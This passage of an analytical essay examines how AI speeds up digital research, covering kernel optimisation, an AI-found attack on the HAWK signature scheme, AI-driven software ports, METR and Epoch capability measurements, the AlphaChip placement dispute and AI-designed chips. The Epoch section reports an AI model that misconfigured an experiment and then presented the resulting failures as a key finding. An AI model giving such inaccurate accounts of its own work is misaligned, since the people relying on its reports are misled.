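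AlphaEvolve also improved kernels, the small programs that carry out the basic calculations on AI chips. It made one kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which shortened training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for the attention calculation in language models 32% faster. Faster kernels make further AI research cheaper. Google has also used AlphaEvolve on circuit designs.

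Google reported all these figures about its own product, and outsiders cannot easily check them. They are believable partly because they are modest. The setting was also unusually favourable, because Google owned the search system, the simulator and the machines, and could deploy a better program without persuading a customer. A hospital with a better scheduling algorithm would first have to fit it to its staff contracts and old software, and probably train people to use it.

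### A signature scheme withdrawn

Some digital results take effect at once because they give people a reason to stop doing something. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000.

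The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. Unlike with 3SUM, the exponent changed enough to matter at the sizes people use.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They may have had earlier warning, so we can't infer from this how long it took to check the attack. They could withdraw HAWK quickly mainly because nobody had deployed it. If banks and phone makers had already built it into their products, the attack would have been an emergency, and replacing HAWK could have taken years. Spending $100,000 on computing may have prevented a very expensive mistake,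 but a measure of innovation that counts new products would not include that benefit.

### Elliptic curves and the limits of search

Elliptic curves look ideal for AI search. Each is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians study the solutions where x and y are fractions, and they can calculate more of these by drawing lines through the ones they already have. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. To prove that a curve has rank at least 32, mathematicians only need to list 32 solutions and have a computer confirm that they are independent.

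Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. The record took eighteen years to rise by one, to 29 in 2024, and then AI-assisted searches raised it to 32 between August and November 2026. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that these searches used the technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so AI sped up the use of an existing human idea. Roughly, the technique starts with a family of curves that all have a high rank and searches it for members with an even higher one.

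Mathematicians most want to know whether ranks have a limit at all, and finding more record curves can't settle that. A curve of rank 33 would rule out a limit of 32 but not a limit of 33 or 100, and a long failure to find a better curve might only mean that the search covered the wrong family. An answer needs a proof that covers infinitely many curves, and no evaluator can score how close a program has come to one. The 3SUM algorithm suggests that AI may still find such a proof, but probably through a model reasoning about the problem rather than a longer search for record curves.

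## Software: from specification to working product

Most software starts from a vague goal, such as making it easier for a shop's customers to return things, unlike a search for high-rank elliptic curves, which starts from an exact one. Someone has to turn the vague goal into a specification before a program can check anything. Developers then write the code, test it, review one another's changes and release the product for customers to use. Automatic checks cover the middle steps far better than the specification at the start or customers' use at the end.

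| Stage | What a program can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is wanted | Almost nothing | Whether the feature is worth having |
| Writing | Whether the code compiles | Whether it will be easy to change later |
| Testing | Whether chosen inputs give the expected results | Which inputs and results to choose |
| Review | Style rules, known security flaws | Whether the change belongs in the product |
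| Release | Whether the new version installs and runs | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Use | How often people use the feature | Whether it helps them |

In the returns example, a test can confirm that the software prints a return label 20 days after a purchase and refuses one after 40, but it can't show whether 30 days is a sensible limit or whether most customers would have preferred an exchange.

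### Porting a program that already works

Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language without changing what it does. It is among the software tasks best suited to AI, because the existing program already defines what the new one should do. Developers can give both versions the same input and compare the results, and they can often reuse the old tests.

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to port it from the language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in handling memory, such as freeing the same piece twice. Rust's compiler rejects most code with such mistakes, so the port also added an automatic check for them.

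According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the rewrite from Zig began with three hours of discussion with Claude about how to translate Zig's patterns, and a trial on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked through all 1,448 files, writing as many as 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked at first. Other copies reviewed every change. They saw only the change itself, were told to assume it was wrong, and caught bugs that the compiler had missed. Claude then fixed errors until Bun passed its whole test suite, which makes over a million checks, on six platforms. The same tests could be used on both versions because they are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

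The tests still missed at least 19 faults, which the team found and fixed later. In one case, a line of Zig that checked an assumption also updated a list of files. The matching line of Rust does nothing in release versions, so the list stopped updating. Another mistake cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects but evidently enough for the tests.

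GitHub took a more gradual approach when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a move from TypeScript to Rust in 128 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can review before merging). GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines, so the reviewers presumably relied heavily on tests. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports the lead engineer's figures for the cost of the rewrite and for having people do it instead.

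| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 535,000 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate for doing it by hand | Three engineers who knew the code, about a year | A whole team, one or two years |
| Who made the estimate | Sumner | The lead engineer |

Nobody did either port by hand, so the estimates are guesses by people who had just led the AI version. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The AI costs also exclude salaries. A team supported the engineer on the Copilot port and people reviewed the changes, although headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*).

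Bun's 11 days also cover only the work up to the merge. Eleven rounds of security review followed, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, first shipped with the new version on June 17, 45 days after the work began. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun that was not yet public. If a port by hand would have taken a year to merge, the AI port was 33 times as fast to that point. But if the port by hand had then needed the same 34 days between merge and first use, the AI port reached users only about nine times as fast.

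### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them on many tasks by looking at how long the same tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise, ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. In simple form, the curve is

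chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. These horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

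A model with a 27-hour horizon would still fail about half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. If β is 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people just under seven hours, 90% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. A developer who can check the answer automatically can tolerate a 50% failure rate and try again, but one who has to read every attempt may prefer to do the work without the model.

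The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those timed on easier ones, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

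Real work seems harder for AI than METR's tasks of the same length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI completed only 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work, because mechanically scored benchmarks favour tidy tasks. That seems right about AI's current ability, but it casts less doubt on the rate of improvement. A company's staff may also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, which benchmark designers try to remove.

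### Work without an answer key

METR has added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models lag on tasks that are hard to score, but Kinniment and colleagues find that they are improving.

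Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research. The graders used the standards they apply to human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

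A score of 82% can still mean that most attempts fail. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten about one time in seven. Someone has to find the faults in the other six attempts, and that may take as long as doing the task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the test, in October. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking that an experiment's code runs does not catch this kind of mistake, so someone has to notice that the setup caused the result.

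The finding that no model passed any task partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If tasks are dropped once AI can do them, models will keep failing the ones that are left. The sample is also small and comes from one organization with its own house style.

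Even so, both METR's and Epoch's results show a difference between checkable work and work that requires judgment. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In a separate analysis of benchmark trends, Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that AI companies have targeted these fields, where programs can verify the answers.

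In software, AI should advance fastest at writing and testing code, and more slowly at deciding what to build. A company that has AI write its code may then have too few people who can say exactly what they want.

### From faster coding to released features

In METR's best-known trial, published in 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the developers took 19% longer when it was allowed. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* describes this as a slowdown from early-2025 models. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

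The developers misjudged their own time by a factor of about 1.5, which is a good reason to distrust developers' reports of modest gains. Such an error matters less for the Bun port, which would still be about six times as fast as one done by hand.

METR then repeated the trial with newer tools and, in a February update (METR, 2026), estimated a speedup instead. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. By then the experiment had become difficult to run. According to Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?*, more participants dropped out because they did not want to give up AI. Developers also held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Those are probably the tasks where AI saves the most time, so the estimates are likely too low. Both trials also predate the models that ported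 Bun, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

Even a reliable estimate of time per task would leave out what happens to the code afterwards. In the study of social scientists, access to Claude Code led to 14% more new projects but no clear increase in papers. Software can similarly stall between being written and being released.

Microsoft tracked GitHub's coding agent for ten months in dotnet/runtime, the core code of its .NET programming platform. The agent opened 878 pull requests and developers merged 535 of them, according to a summary by daily.dev. It succeeded 85% of the time at cleaning up or removing code but only 55% at making code faster. Its overall success rate rose from 42% to about 71% as setup instructions improved, though newer models may have contributed. Reviewing code replaced writing it as the slow stage.

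About two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests. Passing them doesn't guarantee that the code is correct, because an agent that misunderstands what a program should do can write a test that requires the wrong behaviour. Similarly, an AI-written proof can pass when the AI has also written the wrong theorem. Bun's tests were better evidence because they existed before the port.

Changes that pass good tests are often still rejected. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the developers responsible for a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. Their reasons included poor code quality and departures from the project's conventions, which can make later changes harder even when the code works.

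Suppose a team writes 8 changes a day and can review 10. If AI doubles the writing to 16, the team can release at most 10 changes a day, 25% more than before, while 6 more join the review queue. After 20 working days, 120 changes are waiting. Reviewing less carefully would let more changes through, but also more faults. AI reviewers can help, as they did with Bun, but they are most useful when tests can settle disagreements.

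Data from many companies fit this picture. In 2025 Faros AI reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, while the time spent on review rose by 91%. It found no significant improvement at the company level. These are correlations from a firm that sells tools for tracking engineering teams, and AI has improved greatly since. Counting pull requests can also mislead, since a team can double the number without doubling what customers get.

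There is therefore good evidence that AI produces more code, some evidence that it produces more merged changes, and very little evidence that it gives people more features they use. Neither the dotnet record nor METR's trials measured that last effect. To find out, a company would have to give AI tools to randomly chosen teams, then follow their features for a year or so, counting how many reached customers, how many customers kept using them and how many the company later withdrew.

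### Cheaper software and new software

Bun is one of the few cases where one can follow AI-written code all the way to users. With the new version, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed," as Willison quotes Sumner saying. That is a success for a port, which is meant to give users the same program, but it also means that the largest speedups in software so far come from reproducing an existing program.

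Still, ports can be worth having. Sumner wanted fewer crashes, and says the team would never have spent a year on the port, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), GitHub's own account, likewise says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft also moved a live product, Copilot Cowork, from Python to Rust. When costs fall far enough, people take on projects that used to be too expensive, and comparing the new cost with the old one doesn't measure the value of that work.

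Whether this counts as innovation depends on how one defines it. Economists count cheaper production as productivity growth even when the product is old. But a new kind of product can keep producing gains, which a cheaper copy usually can't. The first spreadsheet programs let people who couldn't write code recalculate a whole budget by changing one number. Later ones mostly made this cheaper and more convenient, which was a useful but much smaller change.

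There is some reason to think AI agents are better at the second kind of improvement. Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR in which an agent is like a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth. Iyer concludes that research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile questions, remains the bottleneck. But agents can presumably find much harder improvements now than they could in March, and AI has since found the 3SUM algorithm, which experts had failed to find for decades.

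Cheap coding could also make taste less important. Someone with an idea for a product no longer needs to raise money to hire programmers before trying it, and a company can build ten versions of a feature instead of arguing about which is best. More attempts should produce more successes, even if the ideas are no better on average.

But customers have to do the testing. Suppose 10% of visitors to an online shop buy something, and the owner wants to know whether a new design raises this to 11%. A standard trial needs about 15,000 visitors for each version. With 1,000 visitors a day, testing one new design against the old one takes a month. Even if AI writes ten designs in an afternoon, testing them all against the old one takes five and a half months. At this stage software no longer meets the conditions for a fully digital pipeline, because the decisive test requires new measurements of how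 people behave.

A huge company can test designs on real customers much faster than a small one, which may give companies like Google a larger share of the gains from cheap coding. Simulated customers might help smaller companies discard bad designs early. Iyer cites AI agents built from interviews with 1,052 people, which reproduced those people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But answering a survey is easier than paying for something, so smaller companies would still have to test the best few designs on real customers.

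## Chip design: digital layout and physical manufacture

Chip designers also spend much of their time writing and testing code, but they can rarely fix a faulty chip by sending customers an update. After tape-out, when the design goes to the manufacturer, they need a physical chip for every decisive test, and each new version takes months to make.

### From an idea to a working chip

A project goes through the stages below, though engineers often have to return to an earlier one.

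| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide how much memory and computing hardware the chip gets and how data moves between them |
| Circuit description | They write code that defines what the circuits do at each tick of the chip's clock |
| Functional verification | They test whether the code does what they intended |
| Synthesis | A program turns the code into a list of logic gates and connections |
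| Placement and routing | Engineers and software position the parts and run wires between them |
| Final checks | Programs check signal timing and the manufacturer's design rules |
| Tape-out and fabrication | The manufacturer makes masks, which carry the circuit patterns, and uses them to build the chip layer by layer |
| Packaging and testing | The chip gets its casing and connections, and engineers find out whether it works |

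The circuit code can look like this line of SystemVerilog, which adds an input to a running total at every tick:

```
always_ff @(posedge clk) total <= total + in;
```

If `total` has eight bits, it wraps around to 0 after 255. A short test with small numbers will miss this, and synthesis will turn the mistake into gates.

Chip design typically takes 18 to 24 months, and AI is bringing this below a year, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers and others working on chip projects, found that verification takes up roughly half of project time. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts verification at up to 70% of total effort for some designs.

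Fabricating an advanced chip can take 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Silicon Forward's *The Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing Process* cites a product marketing specialist at the chipmaker Renesas, who gave 16 to 18 weeks for fabrication and another 8 to 10 for packaging and testing. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives 4 to 8 weeks for assembly and testing. These times vary with the chip's complexity, but even the shorter ones are long compared with a software test.

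### Placement as an optimization problem

BlackParrot, a quad-core processor design, contains 220 macros (large ready-made parts, mostly memory) and between 686,000 and 835,000 standard cells (small groups of logic gates), depending on the manufacturing technology. Each of these parts needs a position on the chip, and even 20 different macros can be arranged in 20 fixed positions in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

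Short wires save power and let signals arrive sooner. But if the parts are too close together, there may be no room for the wires between them, a problem called congestion. Spreading the parts out makes the chip larger and more expensive. Every signal also has to arrive before the next tick of the clock, or the chip must run more slowly.

Calculating the final timing and power means routing the whole design, which is too slow to repeat after every move. Placement programs therefore often use a quick stand-in score. The one in Google's AlphaChip, with the weights that its critics used to test it, is

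proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

where each term is a scaled estimate and lower is better. Timing and power are missing from the formula, although shorter wires usually help both.

Google published its method in *Nature* in 2021. A reinforcement learning agent places macros on a grid one at a time, and another algorithm then positions groups of standard cells. The agent receives its reward, the negative of the proxy cost, only after everything is placed. The paper reported that the method produced layouts at least comparable to human ones in under six hours.

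The agent can practise on other chip designs first. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a test on Ariane, an open-source processor, in which an agent without practice took 48 hours to come close to the layout a practised agent produced in six.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

The critics mainly claimed that Google had compared its agent with weak alternatives. A group inside Google, including Igor Markov, argued in a 2022 paper that a better version of simulated annealing beat the agent. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method, makes random changes, such as swapping two macros, and keeps the ones that help. Early on it also accepts some harmful changes to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre layout. An internal committee found that the group's data did not support its conclusions, and Google declined to publish the paper.

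A team at the University of California, San Diego, then tried to replicate the method and reached conclusions similar to those of Markov's group. *Nature* investigated and upheld the paper in 2024, with an addendum. Markov was not satisfied, and Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quotes his conclusion that the agent was slower and worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

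Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had never run the method properly. They said the team had skipped the practice phase, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technologies. The objection about the practice phase is the most serious, since learning from earlier chips was supposed to be the method's main advantage.

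The San Diego team has since repeated its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), whose current version responds to Google's reply. The team started from the pre-trained agent that Google released in 2024, raised the number of processes collecting training data to 256, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On Google's public example, their agent reached a better proxy cost than Google's published run, which is good evidence that they were now training it correctly.

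These are their results for BlackParrot. The timing column adds up how late the slowest signals arrive, so smaller is better. The computing column counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire after routing | Total lateness | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, practised | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
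| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 868 ns | 0.3 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | Under 12 hours of work |

The human experts' layouts had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost, while those from simulated annealing had the best proxy cost and the worst timing. Proxy cost was therefore the wrong target for training an agent on this design. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead, which might capture considerations that the proxy cost formula leaves out.

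This test of BlackParrot used 45-nanometre technology, which Goldie and colleagues regard as unrepresentative. Results were more mixed across nine combinations of design and technology, including newer technologies. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip had better timing in six. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight.

Nobody outside Google can run the decisive comparison, because the agent Google uses was trained on confidential designs. According to DCD, when *Nature* published its addendum, Markov still objected that "none of the major concerns about the Nature paper have been addressed" and that the results could not be reproduced without Google's data. Both sides have competing interests. Goldie and colleagues invented AlphaChip, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Andrew Kahng of the San Diego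 team helped create RePlAce.

Google has continued to use the method. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of Google's AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the third, plus seven in its Axion processors. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Google would have little reason to put bad layouts in a multibillion-dollar product to defend a paper, so the method was probably useful there. But Google's use of it doesn't show whether simulated annealing would have worked as well with the same effort, or how AlphaChip compares with today's commercial tools. The public evidence does not support the claim that reinforcement learning is the best way to place macros.

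Even a perfect placer would save little time on its own. Human experts took less than 12 hours per design in the San Diego test, and the commercial program took about 20 minutes for BlackParrot. Engineers repeat placement many times as a design changes, but most of an 18-month project is spent on other work.

### Circuits written by AI agents

Newer AI systems work on the circuit code itself. The best evidence that this improves a finished chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese account of a technical report OpenAI published in November, the team began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025. One AI redesign of a multiplier made it about 15% smaller and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one.

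OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced the standard-cell area of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%, and it confirmed the improvements while testing the manufactured chip. The whole chip shrank by less than that, if at all, because memory and other parts also take up space. The smaller circuits let the team fit in more computing capacity, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

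OpenAI's models also rewrote circuit code for AMD's flagship graphics processor, which engineers had already optimized heavily. 凤凰网 reports improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI describes this as about a year's normal progress in under five months, or about 2.4 times the usual pace. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture. The 14% was the best result among several circuit blocks, and gains on AMD's next processor were in single digits.

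AI agents can also design a small processor from scratch. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word description, and in twelve hours it produced layouts ready for tape-out without human help. In simulation, the processor runs at 1.48 GHz and performs about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011, but nobody had manufactured the chip. It measures 70 by 70 micrometres, so about 200 copies would fit in a square millimetre.

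Peddie (2026) reports in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that an AI system from the startup Architect Labs wrote the circuit code, tests and supporting software for an AI accelerator in under two weeks. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it is made. This tests whether the logic works on real inputs, but it can't measure how fast a dedicated chip would run or how much power it would use. Peddie calls the project a prototype.

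Simulated results can also overstate a design's advantage when the test programs have been tuned for it. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that an AI-designed processor called Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple existing type of processor in tests before manufacture. Customers will mostly run programs that nobody tuned in advance, and on the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, which is still large.

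People still direct some of this work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested major techniques such as executing instructions out of order, and decided when to stop. Agents wrote and verified the code, then used measurements from an FPGA to choose the next change. People took a larger part in debugging in an earlier case study, *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (December 2025). The 12-hour processor suggests that agents now need less help with small, familiar designs, which have many public examples they can draw on.

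### Why checking is expensive

A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A multiplier is one of the easier circuits to test, because its output need not depend on anything that happened earlier.

Most circuits have memory, and each bit they store doubles the number of possible states. BlackParrot has about 214,000 flip-flops, each storing one bit, so it has up to 2^214,000 states, not counting its larger memories. Engineers simulate a tiny fraction of these and track coverage, a measure of which parts of the design their tests have exercised. Tests with full coverage have reached every part they were meant to reach, but they can still miss a bug that appears only when two parts interact in an unusual order.

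Formal verification can prove that a circuit obeys a rule in every possible state, for example that two processor cores never write to the same memory location at once. But the number of states grows so quickly with a design's size that automatic tools often run out of time or memory, so engineers mostly apply them to small blocks or simplified versions. AI agents that can write millions of lines of Lean could presumably prove much more about circuits than people have had time to.

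A proof would still cover only the rules someone wrote down. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail under real conditions even after coverage is complete, formal proofs have succeeded and software has started up on an emulated chip. Suppose the software switches off an idle part of the chip just as another part asks it for data. The chip may fail even though the software, the power controls and the circuits each meet their own specification, because no specification covered that moment.

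Missing such an error can mean manufacturing the chip again, called a respin, which needs at least some new masks and adds months. A single set of advanced masks costs tens of millions of dollars, and a new design can cost hundreds of millions, according to SemiAnalysis. Intel first switched on its Ice Lake server processor in December 2018 but, after many respins, did not launch it until April 2021, according to SemiAnalysis's chronology. Those 28 months were longer than a chip typically takes to design.

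Few chip projects now get everything right the first time. Historically, about 30% did, according to Harry Foster of Siemens EDA in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The figure fell to 24% and then to 14% in the 2024 survey. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at 5%.

The 5% is only about 16 of the 320 participants working on manufactured chips, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. The survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable than the one between 2024 and 2026. Many participants were also working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Foster cautions that the data do not identify a cause. AI tools have evidently not kept up with the growing difficulty of verification, but the data don't show that they make designs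 worse.

### If design became ten times faster

Suppose design takes D months, manufacturing and testing take F months, and the project needs n manufacturing rounds:

total time = D + n × F

This calculation uses 18 months for D, the lower end of 虎嗅网's range, and 6 months for F, the middle of the Renesas specialist's range of 24 to 28 weeks. AI then cuts D to 1.8 months.

| Manufacturing rounds | Total before | Total after | Speedup | Speedup if design took no time |
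|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 7.8 months | 3.1× | 4× |
| 2 | 30 months | 13.8 months | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 3 | 36 months | 19.8 months | 1.8× | 2× |

Amdahl's law applies here too, and respins increase the share of the work that AI can't speed up. Once design takes 1.8 months, speeding it up further would save at most 1.8 months, while avoiding one respin would save six. Chip companies should therefore use much of the time they save on design to check more thoroughly, even if that delays tape-out by a few weeks.

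A tenfold speedup is also well beyond what companies have reported. If verification accounted for half of the original 18-month design time and AI made everything else in design ten times faster, a project with one manufacturing round would take 15.9 months, a speedup of only 1.5 times. Halving the design time, roughly what 虎嗅网 describes, would give a speedup of 1.6 times.

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its Jalapeño chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for this kind of chip. It credits that speed partly to its models, along with Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software teams. Samples were already running in the lab, but the company planned to start deployment only by the end of the year. In August it was still testing chips for production and preparing the software. So at least several months separated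 a working chip from a chip in use, on top of the manufacturing time.

The example treats F as fixed, which is a little too pessimistic, because wafers spend part of their time in a factory waiting for machines. If a factory holds 12,000 lots, or batches of wafers, and finishes 4,000 a month, a lot takes three months on average. An urgent lot can jump the queue, and a respin that changes only a few layers can sometimes start from partly finished wafers. Better scheduling might shorten the wait for all lots, but each one still has to go through hundreds of steps in order.

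Companies can also design the next chip before the current one is finished. By August, OpenAI's second-generation chip was well advanced and the company had begun work on a third. This overlap can bring out new chips more often without shortening any one project. But designers then have to commit to many decisions before they learn how the previous chip performs in use, and faster design would make this problem worse.

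### Better chips from the same process

A manufacturing process determines how small and efficient a chip's transistors can be. Developing a new process takes physical experiments with materials and machines, but designers can also improve chips made with an existing one. Neither the smaller multiplier in Jalapeño nor the 14% improvement at AMD needed a new kind of transistor. Both still required manufacturing new chips, which takes months.

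Architecture can matter more than individual circuits. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to keep data close to where the chip uses it, because moving data takes time and energy. In the company's tests on three public language models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia systems. These figures are based on each chip's rated power, not measured power. SemiAnalysis ran its benchmark in the lab with OpenAI's engineers, which makes the results more credible than the company's claims alone.

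Design probably doesn't account for the whole lead. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that the chip uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is newer than the one used for the Nvidia chips in the comparison. It also has a newer type of memory. The test also can't separate AI's contribution from that of the engineers, who would have built an efficient chip without AI.

The quickest improvements are to software, because OpenAI can load a faster kernel onto every Jalapeño it has already made, while a smaller multiplier circuit has to wait for the next tape-out. For selected parts of one language model, AI wrote Jalapeño kernels that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those human experts wrote. If these parts took half of the model's running time, the whole model would run about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

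## Computing power as the remaining physical input

Fully digital research needs no samples or patients, but it still needs time on chips that someone has to build and power. How much this limits a field depends mainly on the computation each test requires. In some fields, finding candidates takes a lot of computation but checking each one takes almost none, while in others each test is itself a large computation.

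### When the experiment is a computation

Mathematics is the clearest case of a field where checking results takes little computing power. Most of the computing goes into searching for proofs, so if computing power became scarce, mathematicians would find fewer proofs but could still check all the ones they found.

More searching doesn't always help, either. DeBardeleben describes a system that generated scientific hypotheses over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, and with extra computing it mostly found new connections among existing ideas.

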